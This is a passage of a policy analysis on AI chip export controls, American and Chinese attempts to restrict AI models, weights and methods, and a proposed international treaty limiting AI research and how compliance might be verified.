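Huawei's output also overstates what Chinese factories can do. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made part in one of Huawei's AI chips, although export rules barred TSMC from supplying the company. The November 2026 rule that restricted chip rental also tightened the checks that manufacturers like TSMC must make. According to Morrison Foerster, officials presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and the rule gives a manufacturer fewer ways to show otherwise if the chip's designer is not on an approved list.

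High-bandwidth memory may limit China's output of AI chips as much as processors do. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's main maker of this memory, could produce about two million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. Huawei can also use foreign memory that it stockpiled before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, until that runs out.

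### Whether the controls have backfired

Critics say that tool controls hurt American companies and speed up Chinese ones. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* tested only the first claim. It covered the 30 companies in a leading index of chip stocks, all American or from allied countries, and used their calls with investors to sort them by whether the controls had affected them. It then compared research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls.

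| | Affected companies | Unaffected companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending after the 2019 limits on sales to Huawei | +30% | +30% |
| Patent filings after the 2019 limits | +21% | +12% |
| Research spending after the October 2022 controls | +68% | +27% |

The study found no sign of harm, but it can't show that controls did any good. Most of the companies that the 2022 rules affected were selling to a booming AI market, which would have raised their budgets anyway. Governments were also subsidising the industry. Patent data for the later period were not yet available. The study took its list of companies from an index as it stood in September 2024, so any that had shrunk and dropped out by then are missing.

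Federal Reserve Bank of New York research cited by CEPA, a Washington think tank, found however that the controls cut the market value of American suppliers by $130 billion and reduced their profits and employment. A company can lose sales and still raise its research budget, so the two findings are compatible. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) models a complete break with China, a much harsher policy than the present one, and estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year.

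The evidence on Chinese companies is mixed. CEPA also describes a study that found controls between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* likewise concludes that controls have made China's effort more urgent and better coordinated. Fearing controls, the memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to removing American technology from its factories in 2019, before any significant controls applied to it.

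But China wanted its own tools long before the controls. A 2015 government plan called for domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. China missed the first date and will probably miss the second by years. Chinese toolmakers grew fast before and after 2022, yet in 2023 they supplied only about 10 to 15% of the equipment that factories in China bought. They have done better in etching and cleaning than in lithography, which CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls the most stubborn bottleneck. The controls have probably made China more determined to build lithography machines while making them harder to build. So far the added difficulty has mattered more, which supports Flynn's choice of target.

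### The comparison with the centrifuge

Export controls did little to stop states from building centrifuges because, as Kemp showed, a small team could design one. An EUV machine, by contrast, has more than 100,000 components, and the Chinese effort to build one involves thousands of engineers.

The centrifuge was also a fixed target, whereas leading chips keep improving, so a chipmaker that doesn't improve falls further behind. According to Low and colleagues, SMIC's best process in 2026 was at the level TSMC had reached eight years earlier, while Chinese AI models trail American ones by months. Know-how moves much more slowly in chipmaking than in model-building, though part of the eight-year gap is due to the machines SMIC lacks.

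7 nm chips can do the same calculations as 2 nm chips if their owner buys more of them and pays for the extra electricity. They could be good enough for a government that wants one particular AI capability, just as Zippe's centrifuge, though old and inefficient, was good enough for making a bomb. China's supply of these chips depends on how many DUV machines it can keep running. Imported machines need spare parts and skilled repairs throughout their use, so limiting servicing could reduce output from machines that China already owns.

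## Government attempts to restrict AI models and methods

The limits on American help for Chinese chip factories deny China know-how about making chips. Since January 2025, governments have also tried to restrict AI models and the methods behind them. These restrictions can apply to ideas, model weights or access, which means using a model that stays on its developer's servers.

| Measure | Ideas | Weights | Access | Outcome |
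|---|---|---|---|---|
| American rule on model weights, January 2025 | No | Yes, for the largest closed models | No | Withdrawn without ever being enforced |
| American order to Anthropic, June 2026 | No | Yes, for two models | Yes | Lifted after 18 days |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Yes, unless already public | Yes, for some models that run abroad | No | Consultation closed in November 2026 |

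Access is the only one of these that a government can take back, because a company can cut off a customer in minutes.

### The legal tools

American export rules cover knowledge as well as goods, even when the knowledge never leaves the country. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a German colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to Germany, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to colleagues who are permanent residents of the United States.

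Sharing technology counts as a deemed export only if it releases the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that officials have usually taken "release" to mean handing over something that reveals how the technology works, such as source code. In 2016 they wrote that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily count.

The rule on deemed exports could restrict the spread of tacit knowledge within a company. If the government applied it to training methods, American AI companies would need licences to let many of their own researchers work on them. The government has mostly not tried to control methods like this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that until June 2026 nearly all export controls in AI had applied to chips.

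The export rules generally exempt published technology and software. They also exempt fundamental research, in line with the 1985 directive NSDD-189. The exemptions protect free speech, and there is little point in requiring a licence for something that anyone can download. But they also mean that an engineer might need a licence to explain a controlled method to one foreign colleague, yet be free to publish it worldwide. Export law therefore works best when the owner of the know-how already wants to keep it secret, as frontier AI companies increasingly do.

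The Atomic Energy Act is much stricter. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but under this law information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret". It is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document.

In 1979 the government used the act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. No appeals court had ruled on whether the law could stop people from publishing a secret they had worked out themselves.

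Scher cites the born-secret rule as a precedent for controlling AI ideas, but the rule would be much harder to apply to AI than to nuclear weapons. Few people outside government have a lawful use for a bomb design, whereas thousands of companies use methods for training AI models. Officials would also have to define in advance which ideas are secret, and a definition broad enough to cover the next important idea would cover much ordinary work.

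A milder law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, lets the government block publication of a patent application if disclosure could harm national security. It would apply to few of the most valuable AI methods, because a company that wants to keep a method secret does not apply for a patent on it.

### The January 2025 rule on model weights

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule introduced worldwide licensing of chips, which the Trump administration soon abandoned, and added model weights to the list of controlled technologies. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the new entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a company needed a licence to send their weights to any country. About 29,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed would take 100 days to perform that many operations.

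ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a summary by another law firm, describes a further condition. The rule exempted open-weight models, and also any closed model that took less compute to train than the most advanced open-weight one. The threshold was therefore

T = max(10²⁶, C_open)

where C_open is the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model. If somebody released a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model below that figure would drop off the list.

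This was a sensible way to keep the control from going out of date, as the Pentagon's list of critical technologies had. It suited the goal of protecting a lead that keeps shifting, because there is little reason to withhold a model that is no better than one a rival can download.

The rule was much less suited to keeping a dangerous capability from rivals. Its threshold could only rise, while the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later. A company could then have exported a model with that capability freely.

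The rule also dealt only with companies that sent weights abroad openly, for instance to run a model in a foreign data centre. Its licence requirement would not stop someone from stealing the weights.

GAO reports that companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the department also told its officials not to enforce it. The new administration said the rule stifled American innovation.

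The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the rule 18 months later, in the same November 2026 regulation that restricted chip rental. That regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirms that the government never enforced the rule, so the rule provides no evidence on whether licensing weights would slow a rival.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

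The government's next attempt came on the afternoon of Friday 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to stop all foreign nationals from using them, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect within hours. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were American, so it disabled both models for everyone.

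The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. Officials had sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The letters are quick to issue because the government does not have to publish a proposed rule and wait for comments.

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about the danger of a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that a jailbreak could make Fable useful as a cyber weapon. The administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's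 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Before Fable's release, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no details of the security concern, which makes the government's case hard to assess.

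The legal question was whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who uses Fable sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer. Tech Policy Press observes that the weights stay in the United States and only access to the model's capability crosses the border.

Harvard Law Review doubts that access to a model through the cloud counts as a release of technology. Officials have treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. They could argue that access is a release because a rival can distil a model by training another on its answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make access a deemed export.

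The comparison works well for interpreting the rules but less well for judging the risk. Rebuilding source code from object code is slow, whereas Anthropic had itself accused Chinese companies of distilling its models on a large scale. Congress could close the gap. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, presumably because its members doubted that existing law covered it.

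Harvard Law Review also suggests that Fable might be exempt from the rules as widely disseminated software. This is hard to reconcile with the first argument, because if users never receive the model, it is unclear how Anthropic has disseminated it to them.

Rozenshtein considers another theory, that the controlled technology is the model's answers. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks, so an answer that helped someone build such a tool might need a licence. This theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work.

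To justify the order, officials cited a rule on military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, but the order barred users from every country, according to Harvard Law Review. The company Legion Legaltech challenged it in court on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, after the Commerce Department had reviewed the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

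The think tank R Street Institute argued that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials track goods by serial number. This argument holds for ideas and copied weights. But Anthropic's servers were a very effective chokepoint, and the company had shut off both models by midnight. Enforcement failed instead because nobody could separate foreign users from American ones.

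The order did little to keep AI methods from anyone. Customers had never seen how Anthropic trained the models, and the company's foreign staff still knew what they had already learned. The order stopped rivals from distilling these two models for 18 days, but they could still use any answers they had already collected.

It also shut foreign researchers, perhaps including some who could have fixed the problem, out of their own company's best models. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting control of this kind would make it very difficult for American AI companies to hire the foreigners they depend on. Flynn and Hendrycks expected both controls on algorithms and very strict security to have much the same effect.

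### China's draft catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China proposed to ban or restrict the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* lists core technologies for large language models, AI chip design, and AI that finds software vulnerabilities or writes malicious code. The draft goes further than either American measure in covering know-how directly.

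Under the draft, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which let other software send questions to a model. But a Chinese company could need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's own computers, where the customer might copy the weights. The process would be easier if the company ran the model in its own overseas cloud.

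The Chinese draft is thus nearly the reverse of Washington's June order, which cut off people who could use a model but not see how it worked. The draft would let such people use models but restrict their access to the underlying technology. This approach is better suited to denying rivals know-how and lets companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek keep selling abroad, but it does not prevent distillation.

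The biggest exception is for technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This exempts a lot, since Chinese companies publish many of their methods and release the weights of some of their best models.

The commerce ministry said that exports of open-source technology could qualify for simplified or automatic licences, so a company might still need a licence to release a new model that contains restricted technology. Automatic licences would change little at first, but officials would learn about releases in advance and could later start refusing some. Reuters had reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

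If Beijing did refuse, American developers and everyone else who builds on Chinese open-weight models would lose a free source of ideas. The ministry presents the change as routine, says it does not target any particular country, and expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared.

### The dispute over cryptographic weaknesses

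A dispute in December 2026 concerned discoveries made by AI models and how far the American government should restrict research that could lead to more. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

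In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies imposed these restrictions on ideas and access voluntarily, much as cryptographers had by 1982 agreed to let the NSA read their papers.

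That month, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research. She thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. GCHQ lost its lead to outside researchers, which supports her view. But even a short period of secrecy may be useful in cryptography, because defenders can use the time to replace weak systems. A lead in AI training methods doesn't give other countries a similar chance to protect themselves.

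### A treaty to limit research

These measures are all meant to keep AI models or methods from foreigners while work continues at home. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that governments stop the work everywhere. Scher and colleagues fear that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Under their treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and restrict research into better methods, possibly for decades.

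They want the halt to be global because a partial one would not last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably reach their level in a couple of years.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the treaty would prohibit training another model on that scale, though existing models could stay in use. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to perform various amounts of computation at 40% of their rated speed.

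| Work | Operations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, or developing about half the innovations Barnett studied | Up to 10²¹ | Under 2 days |
| A run that needs approval | 10²² | 18 days |
| A run that the treaty bans | 10²⁴ | 5 years |

An unmonitored group of chips would be too slow to train a banned model in a reasonable time, but fast enough to test many new ideas.

Better ideas would in turn weaken the limits on chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the number of chips that can do what 16 did at the start is

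n = 16 / 3ᵗ

after t years. It falls to a single chip after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers, which they consider both impractical and wrong. They therefore want to restrict the research itself. They also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, and a new approach to AI might need far less compute than today's methods.

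The formula probably overstates how quickly small groups of chips would become dangerous, because most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured help large developers more than small ones. But their work does not rule out a jump that helps at small scale, and the treaty would have to guard against one for decades.

### How compute would help inspectors

Scher's later paper lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects. Governments could pay informants and offer their families asylum. The American financial regulator, for example, gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. He estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview many of them.

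Inspectors would miss many small groups of chips. Their best opportunity would therefore come when researchers needed to test an idea at a larger scale, in the kind of data centre that inspectors would already monitor. Inspectors could review the code for each training run there and allow only methods known before the treaty. A secret team might still find a good idea but would have trouble proving that it worked or using it to train a powerful model.

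American intelligence missed a Soviet centrifuge plant for 34 years, and a useful AI laboratory could be much smaller, so it may be even harder to detect. A government that hid a large data centre could also test its ideas there without inspectors reading the code. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem.

Automating AI research would make secret projects even harder to detect. Such projects now need skilled people, who may talk, resign or inform on their employer. Once AI agents can do the research, a secret project would need only chips and a capable model. Scher and colleagues therefore want a halt before AI can automate research. That leaves little time, because AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies.

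Checking compliance could also leak know-how. Inspectors who read a company's training code might pass its methods to their own governments, and Scher and colleagues list this as a drawback of their plan. Scher suggests that an AI system could review the code and report only violations. Each side would then have to trust that the reviewing system worked and that the company had shown it all the code.

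### Objections about free inquiry

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend it as the lesser evil. Their proposed treaty would make some kinds of computer science illegal, including work that researchers now publish freely, and would reverse the policy of NSDD-189. Scher thinks penalties could include prison. He guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

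The born-secret rule shows that a democracy can tolerate a ban on a narrow kind of knowledge. AI research is much broader, and the same training method may improve both a medical model and a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues would allow specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Scher's later paper leaves open which research to ban, so it is hard to tell how much harmless work would be lost.

A repressive government could also use some of these checks. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors and undercover operations, and he warns that officials could misuse such powers to suppress political opponents or legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because whoever controls the first superintelligent AI might gain unmatched power with little public oversight. Only people who already think such a system is possible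 and fairly near will find this persuasive. Others would object that the checks are sure to reduce freedom, while the danger they guard against is uncertain.

Scher and colleagues concede that no government is yet willing to sign such a treaty, and propose starting with confidence-building measures. By October 2026, the United States and China had agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons and had set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI, according to AsiaOne.
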